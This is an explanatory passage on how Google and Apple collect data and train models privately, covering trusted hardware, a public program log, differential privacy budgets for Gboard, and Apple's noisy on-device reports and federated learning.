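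By September 2026, Google was training Gboard models this way. Phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients, along with a policy listing the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which itself runs in trusted hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log contains both the policy and the key service's software. Outsiders can read the programs in that log.

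The program adds central noise to the training and releases only the resulting models. Fake uploads therefore cannot reduce the noise, and the operator cannot send different models to different phones. The operator also cannot repeat a round to collect several noisy versions of the same result. If a run that releases a model every ten rounds fails in round 206, it can restart only from the saved results of rounds 200 to 205.

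The stored uploads also make it possible to space out each device's participation. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, a device took part at most three times, compared with eight under the old system. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model matched the previous one on typing speed and on how often users corrected its suggestions. Its concentrated differential privacy parameter $\rho$ over all of training was 0.215, down from 0.641 for the previous model.

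At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, these values correspond to $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7 and 8.3. Under the new budget, someone who sees all the released models has at most about a 0.002% chance of picking a client's data from a million candidates. This protection is far stronger than that of the settings Kairouz and colleagues used to preserve accuracy, but the largest models trained in the new system so far have only ten million weights.

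Users must now trust the chip makers, AMD and Intel, the software on their phones that checks the log, and the people who review the published programs. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses. A successful attack could also do more damage than before, because the server stores encrypted training data instead of receiving sums of gradients. The keys expire after a set time, but the system enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

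In May 2026 Google introduced a system that combines trusted hardware with cryptography. Gascón and Raykova describe its use for statistics from SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server adds the messages without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the sum, and they decrypt it only with noise added. All of this runs in trusted hardware, so a side channel alone should not expose an individual message. Users still have to trust that the server does not control the committees. The system produces statistics and does not train models.

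### What Apple runs

In April 2025, Apple described how it collects trends for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from users who agree to share device analytics. For custom emoji, it asks randomly chosen phones whether they have seen a particular piece of a prompt. A phone sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes at random. Apple sets the randomness so that a term becomes visible only after hundreds of people have used it. It says it does not link answers to an IP address or account.

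For email summaries, Apple generates artificial messages and sends their embeddings to phones. Each phone compares them with a few recent emails and sends back a noisy report of which artificial message is closest. The emails stay on the phone. Apple says it does not train its foundation models on users' private data.

Because each phone randomises its own answer, sybils cannot remove that noise. Users must trust the phone's software to add the noise and Apple to choose enough of it. The announcement gives no $\varepsilon$, so outsiders cannot calculate how well a single answer is protected. Roth, Noble and colleagues (2019) reported that an earlier Apple system had been criticised for allowing a very high privacy budget and renewing it every day.

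Apple also uses federated learning for some models. Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, trained a model that chooses which app should handle a spoken request. In simulations with $\varepsilon = 2$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and 10,000 devices per round, its accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training. These simulations combined the updates and then added the noise centrally. In a live system, users would have to trust whoever did this.
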